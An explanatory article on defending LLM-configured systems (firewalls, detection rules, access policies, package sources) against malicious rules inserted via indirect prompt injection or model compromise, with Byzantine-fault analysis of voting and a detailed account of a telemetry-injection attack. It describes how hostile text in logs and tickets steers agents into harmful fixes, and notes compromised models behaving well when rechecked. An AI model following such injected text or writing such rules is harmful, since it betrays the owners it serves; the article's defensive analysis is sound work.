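# Malicious rules in systems configured by language models: how prompt injection and model compromise insert them, and how to limit the damage

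## How a language model comes to write a system's rules, and what makes a rule malicious

Computer systems depend on rules, which are stored instructions that a system applies automatically once they take effect. A firewall's rules specify which network connections to allow and which to drop. An intrusion detection system's rules describe patterns that trigger an alert, and an identity service's rules set the conditions under which staff may sign in. Administrators used to write nearly all of these rules by hand. They now leave part of the drafting to large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and produce text, including structured text such as rules and commands. An LLM is called an agent when it is connected to tools that let it read data or change a system.

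Having a language model write a system's rules saves time, but it also gives outsiders a new way to attack the system. The model drafts rules from data that other people wrote, and an attacker who wrote some of that data can steer the model into writing a rule that works against the system's owner. A compromised model could write the same rule even if the data contained nothing malicious.

### The configuration loop

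Most of these systems run the same loop. The model reads data such as alerts, logs, tickets and documents, and proposes a rule. A person or a program checks the proposal. An enforcement component, such as a firewall's management software, then applies it. A rule is called "proposed" until it is applied and "live" while it is in force.

Red Hat (2026) describes a full version of the loop, built around its automation software. It starts when someone files a ticket to let a client machine reach a database on port 5432 (a port number directs traffic to one program on a machine). The automation software compares the firewalls' live configuration with the intended configuration on file, and stops if the two differ. The model then traces the path between the machines across two firewalls and returns proposed rules as structured data. The software turns these into a pull request, a proposed edit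 that colleagues review before it takes effect. An engineer approves the edit, a change board approves the deployment, and the software installs the rules or rolls them back if installation fails. The model never connects to a firewall or receives a password.

This design is careful, but its two approvals are less independent than they look, because the model also writes the rationale that the engineer reads and the risk summary that the board reads. Both can inspect the rule itself, but the explanations come from the model whose work they are checking.

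Other designs install rules without human approval. *ACE* (Ceesay, Sahay and colleagues, 2026) presents a laboratory prototype that turns alerts into live detection rules. A model describes each alert in plain language and ranks the official security controls relevant to it. Ordinary code then extracts an identifying detail from the alert, inserts it into a template and copies the finished rule to the detection system. In a test with eight simulated attacks, the prototype generated rules for three and installed all of those rules.

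The model writes none of the rule text in that prototype, so an attacker cannot make it write a malicious rule directly, but can still influence the details that the code puts into the rule template. The code looks for these details in a fixed order, beginning with the user-agent string (which identifies the browser) and the host name and address in a web request. Whoever sent the traffic filled in those fields. Unless the code screens out common values, an attacker who copies the user-agent string of a popular browser could in principle cause the code to produce a rule that matches ordinary visitors.

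*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) examined thirteen LLM systems for network and IT operations. Eight only read data and gave advice, while five could propose changes or execute them within limits. No evaluation covered the whole process from proposal through independent checking and execution to rollback, so the evidence is thinnest where the systems have the most power to do harm. Vendors are nevertheless moving towards greater autonomy. Palo Alto Networks' *Scale Network Security beyond Human Limits* advertises firewall agents that begin work on a schedule or when an incident occurs, without a request from a person.

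### Five kinds of rule

A firewall entry is the most familiar product of the loop. *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025) describes a system that translates an administrator's description of which traffic to allow into the settings of a particular make of firewall. *RulePilot* (2025) does something similar for detection rules, the patterns that trigger alerts on a security team's monitoring platform. The agent described in Google Cloud's *Use the Detection Engineering Agent* drafts detection rules from security blogs and internal findings, but an engineer has to review each draft and add it by hand.

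Access grants determine who may use what. Microsoft offers an agent that checks daily for users and applications that no sign-in policy covers, and writes a policy to cover them. Each new policy starts in report-only mode, which records what the policy would have done without enforcing it.

Package sources, which get less attention, are the entries that specify which servers a computer downloads software from. An agent that sets up machines or builds programs may well edit them. Agent settings control which tools an agent may call, which servers it connects to, and what it must ask permission for. Google Cloud's recommended set-up includes a settings file that names a server and the scope of access to it, and a file of standing instructions that apply to every request.

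| Kind of rule | An ordinary example | A malicious counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall entry | Let the application server reach the database | Let an outside machine reach the database |
| Detection rule | Alert on repeated failed log-ins | Alert on repeated failed log-ins, except from one address |
| Access grant | Require a second proof of identity for the payroll system | Require it from everyone except one account |
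| Package source | Download software from the company's own server | Prefer a server that the attacker runs |
| Agent setting | Ask a person before running a command | Run commands without asking |

Several of the malicious versions differ from the ordinary ones by a single exception. Administrators write exceptions all the time, for good reasons.

### Why a bad rule is worse than a bad action

A bad rule keeps taking effect after an agent writes it, whereas deleting a file by mistake is a single harmful act. A firewall applies the rule to each new connection without consulting the model again, so ending the session, repairing the model or switching off the agent doesn't remove it. According to Microsoft's documentation, removing the access-policy agent deletes its activity data and suggestions but leaves in place every policy that an administrator created or updated on its advice.

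A rule also affects more than an action does. A changed package source affects every machine that uses the configuration, including those the company installs next year. The rule sits among perhaps hundreds of others in the same format, with nothing to show that it came from an attacker.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a real attack of this kind on the ChatGPT application for Mac computers. A single encounter with hostile text in a website or document caused the application to save an instruction in its memory feature, which stores a user's preferences between conversations. From then on, the application sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reviews thirty-six studies and incidents and lists the shift from temporary to lasting effects among the main changes in such attacks since 2022.

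A rule is malicious when an attacker, or the model, chose its content to serve a goal other than the owner's. The rule's text does not show this purpose, since an engineer who mistypes an address can write exactly the rule an attacker wanted. A check on a proposed rule can therefore establish that it breaks a stated requirement, but not why it does so.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the best-known way to make an uncompromised model write a malicious rule. The attacker places text in the model's input that makes the model serve the attacker instead of its user. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in data that the model reads, and the user is the victim. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023)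 introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it against code-completion tools and Bing's chatbot, among other systems.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simple example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one applicant has hidden a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the application.

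Indirect prompt injection matters more for the configuration loop because outsiders write much of what the model reads. Customers open tickets, and strangers publish the blog posts that an agent uses to draft detection rules. Outsiders also write part of a web server's log, because the server records details of each request and the sender chooses many of them.

SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, and programmers have largely solved it. An attacker types a database command into a form that expects, say, a name, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the database the programmer's command and the user's input separately, so that it can never run the input as a command. An LLM has no equivalent, because it receives the owner's instructions and the contents of a log as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts what comes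 next.

Developers attach labels that mark which passages come from the user and which from a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of these labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recover the label. Because the wording never varied, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then labelled text written in the style of a user as tool output. In three of the models, the probe still rated it as user text with a probability of 79% to 88%, so the style had outweighed the label. A probe gives indirect evidence of how a model treats its input, but the same study found that attacks succeeded more often as this confusion increased.

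Labels and warnings are still worth having. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls them useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. This is unproven, but it is the sensible assumption for anyone who has to secure a firewall this year.

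Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners surveyed by the security foundation OWASP ranked prompt injection first among LLM risks in August 2026, for the third year running, although recorded incidents alone would have left it outside the top ten. OWASP says teams work hard to stop it, so few clean cases reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had rarely tried.

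### The confused deputy

Prompt injection is dangerous in this setting because the agent has authority that the attacker lacks. Security engineers call a privileged program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, describes the original case, at a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own directory to keep usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the file because the compiler had permission to write there.

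Every component had done what its programmers intended. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having one authority from the company and another from the user, with no way to indicate which it was using. He proposed using capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler, so the trick fails.

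An agent that writes firewall rules is in the same position as Hardy's compiler: it acts with its owner's authority on input that comes partly from strangers. David C argues that the agent's case is worse, because programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, whereas an LLM is "inherently confusable" and its owner can only limit the damage. He cites a rule of thumb that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under a strict application of this rule, an agent that reads web logs would have only a stranger's privileges, which on a firewall means none. This is the reason for letting the model propose rules while a separate component enforces them. *PocketAgents* (2026) makes the same separation for automated defence, and warns against letting a model call enforcement tools directly or turning its free-form prose into network changes.

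### A small network, and two bad rules

For example, a company might have a web server at 10.0.1.10, which the public reaches on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. Its database, at 10.0.2.20, listens on port 5432, and only the web server may reach it. Administrators manage the firewall from the subnet 10.0.9.0/24, a block of 256 addresses that begin with 10.0.9. An agent reads the company's logs and tickets and writes the firewall's rules.

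| Rule | From | To | Port | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing: public website | Anywhere | 10.0.1.10 | 443 | Allow |
| Existing: website to database | 10.0.1.10 | 10.0.2.20 | 5432 | Allow |
| Faulty | Anywhere | Anywhere | 443 | Drop |
| Malicious, labelled "backup vendor" | 203.0.113.7 | 10.0.2.20 | 5432 | Allow |

Suppose the logs show a burst of hostile requests to the website. The agent should block the sender, but it misjudges the scope and writes a rule that drops all traffic to port 443. Nobody intended this. Customers can't reach the website and complain, and an administrator probably finds the rule within the hour.

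The malicious rule begins with a ticket containing a passage written by an attacker, which the model treats as a request from the company's own staff. The agent writes a rule that lets one outside machine reach the database and labels it as backup access, which looks ordinary because many companies pay an outside firm to keep backups. Unlike the faulty rule, the malicious one gives no obvious sign that anything is wrong. The website works as before, no alarm sounds and no customer calls. Engineers class both failures as Byzantine faults, in which a component may do anything, including send plausible but false information.

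*Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* suggests screening proposed rules for unsafe patterns such as permits from anywhere to anywhere, broad wildcards and missing directions. The malicious rule would pass this screening because it names one source, one destination and one port. It has nearly the same form as the request that begins Red Hat's workflow.

The company can limit the damage at three points. Before the agent proposes anything, the company can restrict whose text reaches the model and what the agent is allowed to access or change. It can also protect the agent's own settings, because Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that in some attacks an agent's output redefined the sandbox, the enclosed environment meant to contain it. Before the rule goes live, a program outside the model can check it against the requirement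 that only the web server reaches the database, and reject it if it breaks that requirement, whatever its label. After the rule goes live, the company can watch for unexpected connections and return the firewall to an earlier state. Restoring the firewall shuts out 203.0.113.7, but that machine keeps any records it has already copied.

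## Deciding which failure to plan for: faulty or compromised output

The company in the example has one rule that drops its customers' traffic by mistake and another that lets an attacker's machine reach the database. It could try to fix both by asking the model again, testing each rule before installing it, or having several models vote. Engineers developed these remedies for accidental errors, which they hoped would be rare and unrelated to one another, but an attacker can cause errors as often as he likes and aim them all at the same weakness.

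A company whose model reads text written by strangers should therefore plan for compromised output, where an attacker chose the wrong result, as well as faulty output, where the error is accidental. A defence that stops a harmful rule chosen by an attacker will also stop the same rule when it appears by accident, but a defence designed for accidents may do nothing to stop an attacker.

### Crashes and traitors

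The mildest failure is a crash, in which a component stops and gives no answer. If at most f copies of a component can crash, f + 1 copies are enough, because at least one will keep running and give the right answer. This no longer works if a component can give wrong answers, and the problem is harder still if it can give different answers to different parts of the system.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease studied and named that hardest case in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). Several divisions of a Byzantine army surround a city. Their generals can communicate only by messenger, and some of them are traitors. In the simplest version, one commander sends an order to his lieutenants. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

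Three generals cannot manage this if one of them may be a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that he was told to retreat. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent different orders, because he receives the same messages in both cases. He has to attack, since the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who is told to retreat has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat by sending them different orders.

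The result extends to larger groups. Suppose some method let 3f generals cope with f traitors. Three generals could then each simulate f of them, and one traitor among the three would control only f simulated generals. The method would then work for three generals and one traitor, which is impossible. Coping with f traitors therefore takes at least 3f + 1 generals, or four for one traitor.

Four generals are also enough to tolerate one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each follows the majority of the three reports he has. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two honest reports, which form a majority. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and hold the same three reports, so they make the same decision. Unforgeable signatures make the problem easier, because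 a commander who signs two conflicting orders exposes himself.

A company that wants several models to vote on a firewall rule needs fewer models than there must be generals. The generals' difficulty comes mostly from having to establish what each of them told the others. If each model instead submits its rule once to an ordinary program that counts the votes, no model can send different rules to different recipients. With 2f + 1 models, the f + 1 that work correctly can then outvote f faulty or compromised ones, so three models are enough to tolerate one failure.

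This saving depends on a trustworthy counting program and on honest models that submit the same rule. Lamport and colleagues pointed out that majority voting assumes that all working processors produce the same output, which is true only if they receive the same input. They also noted that if a sensor sends a bad value, their solution can guarantee only that every processor uses the same bad value. In the company's case, the input is a ticket partly written by an attacker.

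### Why one output does not reveal an attacker

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to groups of LLM agents and divides Byzantine agents into two kinds. A faulty agent follows the agreed procedure but gives wrong answers because of internal errors, limited ability or uncertainty. An adversarial agent departs from the procedure and may do anything, such as deliberately giving wrong answers or telling different neighbours different things. The paper counts both as Byzantine because other agents cannot tell them apart. For example, a rule with a wrong address has the same text whether the address was mistyped or chosen deliberately, and a capable model can write an equally sensible explanation in either case.

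Asking the model again gives only a little more evidence of whether it is faulty or compromised. Lee and colleagues describe faulty agents as temporarily Byzantine, because further rounds of discussion may correct them. But a faulty model may misread an ambiguous ticket the same way every time, and a compromised one can behave well whenever it expects to be checked again.

Prompt injection doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the model follows its normal procedure and nobody has altered it, yet an attacker chose its answer. For planning, it belongs with adversarial failures because an attacker can choose the error. Papers also differ in what they mean by "Byzantine". *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a set of security tests for groups of agents, uses the word only for an agent that produces inconsistent or nonsensical output, and treats secret cooperation between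 agents as a separate attack. Defences that pass a test of this narrow kind may still fail against a plausible lie.

The 1982 paper already made this distinction for signatures. Simple arithmetic with a secret number is enough to protect against random malfunction, because a broken processor is very unlikely to produce a valid signature by chance. The designer needs cryptography against "malicious intelligence", because an intelligent opponent searches for a valid signature, even if the one it finds is the same one a fault might have produced.

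### What a 95% check is worth

Suppose the company's agent writes 2,000 rules a year and 1% of them, or 20, are faulty. A check that catches 95% of the faulty rules lets through one a year on average, which may well do little harm.

Now suppose an attacker can get the agent to propose 20 different bad rules, each with the same 5% chance of passing the check. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, and it will be a rule the attacker wanted. Better checks help in both cases, but an attacker can offset some of the improvement by trying more often.

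| Share of bad rules the check catches | Faulty rules that pass, out of 20 | Chance that an attacker passes at least one in 20 tries | Tries needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 64% | 45 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% | 230 |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 2% | 2,302 |

These figures assume that the tries are independent. If the attacker's rules all resemble one another, a check that catches the first will probably catch the rest, and the table overstates the danger. If he knows what the check misses, his first try is almost certain to succeed, and the danger is much greater than the table shows. For example, a check that looks only for rules admitting traffic from anywhere to anywhere will always pass a rule that admits one machine. He could learn what the check misses by buying the same product and practising on it, or by reading the reasons the system gives for its refusals.

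Watching for bursts of refusals is also a simple precaution. At a 5% pass rate, an attacker who works by trial and error collects 19 refusals, on average, before his first success. The company's ordinary mistakes produce about 19 refusals in a year, so if 19 arrive in one afternoon, someone should stop the agent and read the tickets. This won't catch an attacker who practised elsewhere, but it makes guessing harder. Because repeated attempts raise the chance of success, a success rate for attacks means little unless the tester states how many attempts he allowed.

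### What voting gains, and when it gains nothing

In theory, voting can greatly reduce errors. Suppose three copies of a model are each wrong 1% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that at least two are wrong, making the majority wrong, is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The company could then expect fewer than one bad rule among its 2,000, down from 20.

The calculation holds only if the copies fail independently. Three copies with the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, also share blind spots and any backdoor trained into them. If they also read the same log, a passage in it that steers one will probably steer all three. In the extreme case, the copies always fail together, and the vote is wrong exactly as often as a single copy. The vote may even do harm, because an engineer who sees three models agree is likely to look less closely.

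Programmers faced the same difficulty long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately and the system follows the majority result. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random test cases.

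Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases if the failures had been independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

Some of the shared mistakes were conceptual. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false at the program's limited precision. Having programs written at two universities did not prevent shared mistakes, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both.

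Knight and Leveson tested only one small program, and they concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works. Some supporters of the method objected so strongly that the two researchers published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton, who found that using several versions can still bring useful gains even when their failures aren't independent.

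Both positions can be right, because ten times as many joint failures as expected is still a small number if the expected number was tiny. But it is hard to know how small the number is. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

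### How often language models fail together

Recent measurements find strong correlation between the errors of different LLMs. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models from five families judge the same true or false claims, and studied how often two of them accept the same false one. For two models that are each wrong with probability p, the chance that both are wrong is

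p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two always fail together.

The researchers took the models' judgements from their text and, using probes, from their internal activity. With one type of probe, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. Mixing families therefore made errors less alike, but it hardly reduced the failure that matters here, which is both models accepting the same false claim. That happened with 9.8% of false claims for same-family pairs and 8.9% for mixed pairs. With another type of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The models' individual accuracy varied so much that it mattered more than who had built them.

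With p at 1% and ρ at 0.26, the formula gives a 0.27% chance that two given copies are both wrong, against 0.01% if they were independent. The chance of a wrong majority in the company's three-copy vote is then between 0.27%, if the third copy fails whenever the other two do, and 0.80%, if all three never fail at once. Voting still beats a single copy's 1% error rate, but its error rate is roughly 9 to 27 times the promised 0.03%. This is only an illustration, since the models in the study were wrong far more than 1% of the time and the correlation may differ for rarer errors.

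The width of that range also shows that correlations between pairs do not determine how often a whole group fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas a statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair predicted 2.3%. Voting cannot correct an answer that every model gets wrong, so the rate of these shared failures limits how accurate voting can be. The measured rate is uncertain, because 17 is a small number of cases and a mistake in the answer key would also count as a failure by every model, but the limit exists whatever the true rate is.

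A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. When several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, on average. A firewall rule can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so models that make unprompted mistakes about a rule may disagree more often. When they disagree, the system can refuse to install anything and call an engineer. An attacker who dictates the rule removes that disagreement, since every copy he steers will write the same rule.

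Buying models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors will be independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. The study also found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors, so using better models will not necessarily make voting safer.

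A human reviewer may add more variety than another model does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasting differs greatly from reviewing firewall rules, but the comparison supports giving one of three votes to an engineer who reads the original ticket.

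### Groups of models that must agree

The calculations so far assume that a program does the counting. Some designs instead let the models discuss a question until they agree. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested this with a deliberately easy task. Each agent starts with a number between 0 and 50 and has no reason to prefer any particular result. In every round, each agent proposes a number, gives a reason and reads the others' proposals. The agents then vote on whether to stop, and the game ends when two thirds vote to stop or after 50 rounds. A run succeeds if all honest agents finish with the same number, which at least one of them started with.

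Only 41.6% of 600 runs without a traitor succeeded. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Groups of sixteen did worse than groups of four. Mentioning possible traitors in the instructions cut the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none were present.

The researchers then added one to four traitors to eight honest agents and ran each combination 25 times. The success rate fell further. Most failures were runs that timed out, and the traitors rarely led the group to a wrong result. For a firewall, a stalled discussion means no new rule goes live. That is safe if the proposed rule would have opened a path to the database, but harmful if the company needed a new rule to block an attack in progress.

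The models tested were small, came from one family and faced one kind of traitor, and current models may do much better. The traitors were also weaker than Lamport's, since they had to send everyone the same message. Still, a few lines of code would solve the version of the game without traitors in a single round, for instance by taking the lowest starting number, so there is little reason to leave such a procedure to a discussion between models.

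Lee and colleagues tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol. Four honest copies worked on competition mathematics problems alongside three adversarial agents, which sent wrong answers from a weaker model and claimed complete confidence in them. On their own, the honest copies solved every problem. The researchers first had the agents combine their answers using an existing method that gives more weight to agents that report high confidence, and the honest copies' accuracy fell to 10%.

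Their own method did far better. Each agent scores the other agents' answers itself, discards up to three that it rates below its own, and then revises its answer. After six rounds the honest copies were right 93% of the time, compared with 10%, but they would have done better still by ignoring everyone else. The method also requires honest agents to recognise a good answer. They can check the answer to a mathematics problem by working it out again, but to check a ticket that asks for backup access, they would have to know whether the company really hired that vendor.

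The failure of the confidence-based method shows that the configuration loop should not count a model's stated confidence, its risk rating or the label on a rule towards approving that rule. An attacker who controls the model's output also controls all three.

### Whether the classical guarantees carry over

Researchers disagree about how much of the theory from 1982 applies to language models. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) argues that its guarantees do not apply. According to Chu, they assume deterministic behaviour that others can verify, whereas an LLM may answer the same question differently each time and its reasoning is opaque. They also assume a fixed number of traitors, but an attack can spread from one agent to the next. Berdoz and colleagues write only that it is unclear how the guarantees carry over to language models.

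Chu supports the stronger claim by citing *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) as a proof that LLM agents need new verification methods that no classical protocol provides, but the paper contains no such proof. It instead builds a system from classical parts. Worker agents write answers, and evaluator agents score them. An established broadcast protocol ensures that all evaluators receive the same material. The system then combines the scores using a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. A few extreme scores can shift this point only slightly.

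Jo and Park tried this on an example with eight honest evaluators and added dishonest ones that gave a malicious answer full marks and every honest answer zero. The system chose a correct answer with up to six dishonest evaluators, the limit the researchers had set for the method. With seven, it chose the malicious answer, even though honest evaluators still outnumbered dishonest ones eight to seven. Jo and Park also warn that the median becomes easier to manipulate when honest evaluators disagree widely. In an earlier run of the same example, honest scores for the winning answer ranged from 66 to 100.

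Separating agreement from correctness resolves much of the dispute. Guaranteed agreement means that all honest participants end up with the same value. This guarantee also holds for language models, provided that ordinary code relays and counts the answers and no more than f participants are traitors. A model's randomness affects which answer it submits, but the code handles every answer the same way. The agents in *Can AI Agents Agree?* had no such guarantee because the models carried out the procedure themselves.

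Chu's objection has force when applied to correctness. A majority is right only if most of the honest participants produce the same right answer, and honest models may write different rules from one ticket, or the same wrong rule. Programmers can reduce the first problem by converting rules to a standard form before comparing them, so that "10.0.1.10" and "10.0.1.10/32", two ways of writing one address, count as the same vote. Voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the models share.

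The limit on the number of traitors is even harder to justify. In the Byzantine generals problem, an enemy has to corrupt the generals one at a time. A single malicious ticket can compromise every model at once if they all read it, and no theorem guarantees a correct result when every participant is a traitor. Giving the models separate inputs would help more than adding models. For example, one model could read the ticket while another sees only the proposed rule and the company's list of approved vendors, which no outsider can edit.

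### Matching the remedy to the failure

Unlike these votes, a deterministic check, such as the program that tests whether only the web server can reach the database, always gives the same verdict on the same rule. It doesn't read the ticket, so nothing an attacker writes there can change its verdict on a given rule. If the programmers wrote it correctly, it catches every breach of the requirements they put into it and misses any harm those requirements leave out, so it has no general catch rate such as 95%.

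| Remedy | Crash | Faulty output | Compromised output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same model again | Works if the cause was temporary | Helps if the error was chance; a misread ticket may produce the same error again | Fails while the hostile text remains in the input, and gives the attacker another try |
| Test the rule on sample traffic | Does not apply, since there is no rule to test | Catches errors that affect the traffic in the sample | Misses a rule that leaves the sample traffic alone, as the "backup vendor" rule would |
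| Let several copies vote | Works with f + 1 copies for f crashes | Helps to the extent that the copies fail on different tickets | Works only if the attacker reaches a minority of the copies |
| Have a second model review the rule | Works if the second model can take over | Catches some errors, but fewer than independence would predict | Helps if the reviewer has different weights and never reads the hostile text |
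| Run a deterministic check | Does not apply, since there is no rule to check | Catches every breach of a requirement it contains | Catches the same breaches, whatever the rule's label; misses harm that no requirement covers |

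## Tracing how hostile text reaches the model that writes the rules

Several of these remedies work only if the attacker's text reaches one model but not another. The company therefore needs to know which of the agent's inputs an outsider can write to, and which rules those inputs can influence. Security engineers call this taint analysis. They mark data from an untrusted source as tainted and follow it through the system to see what it affects.

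### Listing the inputs and their writers

Tracing starts with a list of everything the agent can read. User input is only a small part of this, and most agents fetch more data during a session, so the list should include every log, ticket queue, document store and website that the agent's tools can open, even those it rarely opens. Recordings of past sessions can reveal sources that nobody remembered.

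The company then notes who can write to each field of each input, because a single line of a log can contain text from several sources. When a visitor asks for a page that doesn't exist, the web server supplies the time and the error code. The line also includes the visitor's network address, and an attacker may be able to choose between several addresses but can't write a sentence in one. He can write whatever he likes in the free-text fields, which are the name of the missing page, the site the visitor came from and the name of the browser.

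Text also moves from one input to another. If the agent summarises the web log in a ticket, visitors to the website can influence what the ticket says, so the next reader should trust it no more than the log. The same applies to any notes the agent keeps between sessions.

The last step is to trace each input to the rules it can influence. An input can influence any rule the agent can write in a session that includes that input, even a rule on an unrelated subject. For example, an agent that reads errors about missing web pages can add a new package source as a result.

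For the company in the example, the list might look like this:

| Input | Who can write to it | What an outsider can put there |
|---|---|---|
| Web server's log | Anyone on the internet | Free text in several fields of a failed request |
| Firewall's log | Anyone who tries to connect | Addresses and port numbers only |
| Database's log | The web server, when it passes on visitors' requests | Free text, if the database records queries that fail |
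| Tickets | Staff, and customers who write to the help desk | Free text, and a chance to pose as staff |
| List of approved vendors | Finance staff | Nothing, unless someone copies names from tickets |
| Agent's notes from earlier sessions | The agent | Whatever the agent copied from other inputs |

The database's log is easy to overlook, but it may contain text from outsiders. Although the firewall keeps them away from the database, the web server passes on parts of what they send. Since the agent can write any firewall rule in any session, a stranger's text in one of these logs could lead to the "backup vendor" rule just as a ticket could. The agent's settings belong on the list too, because whoever changes them influences every later session.

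### From a failed request to a harmful fix

The most reliable way for an outsider to write in a log is to cause an error. A well-designed application records the input that caused a failure, such as the address of a page that doesn't exist or a user name that nobody has registered, so that programmers can see what went wrong.

In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues exploited this habit in a complete attack on agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. These agents rely on telemetry (the logs, metrics and traces that a running system records about itself). The attacker in these experiments had no account on the target system and did not know which model or agent it used.

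The attack begins with a program that explores the public website and lists the places that accept input. A second program sends requests that are likely to fail, with the attacker's text in every field it can alter. On a social networking application, 120 such requests put the text into 29 telemetry entries. The burst of errors also sets off an alert, which starts the agent, so the attacker can choose when the agent reads the text. In the main experiments, the alert went off after more than 100 errors in a minute.

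The hostile text combines a false explanation of the errors with a harmful fix. In one demonstration, the attacker blamed the missing pages on a web server too old for the site's encryption settings and recommended an upgrade from a package source the attacker had chosen. The text entered the log as the name of a nonexistent user. The agent adopted both the explanation and the fix, even though a user name should not contain repair advice.

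The agent then made the false diagnosis more convincing. It looked up the exact version of the web server, which the attacker's text had not mentioned, and included it in its report. An engineer approving the fix would have seen correct technical details next to the false explanation. Red Hat's workflow has the same weakness, because the model writes the rationale that reviewers read.

Pasquini and colleagues tried the attack on three applications: the social network, an online shop and a hotel booking system. They used two agent designs, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and aimed for three harmful fixes:

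- adding a malicious package source
- downgrading a service to a version with a known flaw, which can also happen when a company restores an old state after an incident
- weakening the configuration, for example by switching health checks from encrypted to unencrypted connections

The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials. They report an average success rate of 90%, but their breakdown of failures lists 20, which gives 89%. A trial counted as a success if the agent's answer matched the attacker's fix. Another language model judged whether it did, and the researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes.

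The attack's success rate varied most by application, from 97% of trials on the social network to 92% on the shop and 82% on the hotel system. On the hotel system, outsiders could insert text only into web addresses recorded in traces, and the encoding of those addresses garbled it. The attack succeeded in 96% of trials against GPT-4o and 84% against GPT-4.1. Attacks that proposed a downgrade succeeded slightly more often than those that proposed either of the other two fixes, perhaps because engineers often downgrade software to cure a fault.

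The attack also worked without an alert. When the researchers ran the more resistant of the two agent designs on a schedule, using GPT-4.1, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

The researchers used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 and one of GPT-4.1 from April 2025. Newer models resist injected text much better, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of how an agent bought today would behave. But hostile text can still reach the agent's input, whichever model it uses, because web servers still record failed requests.

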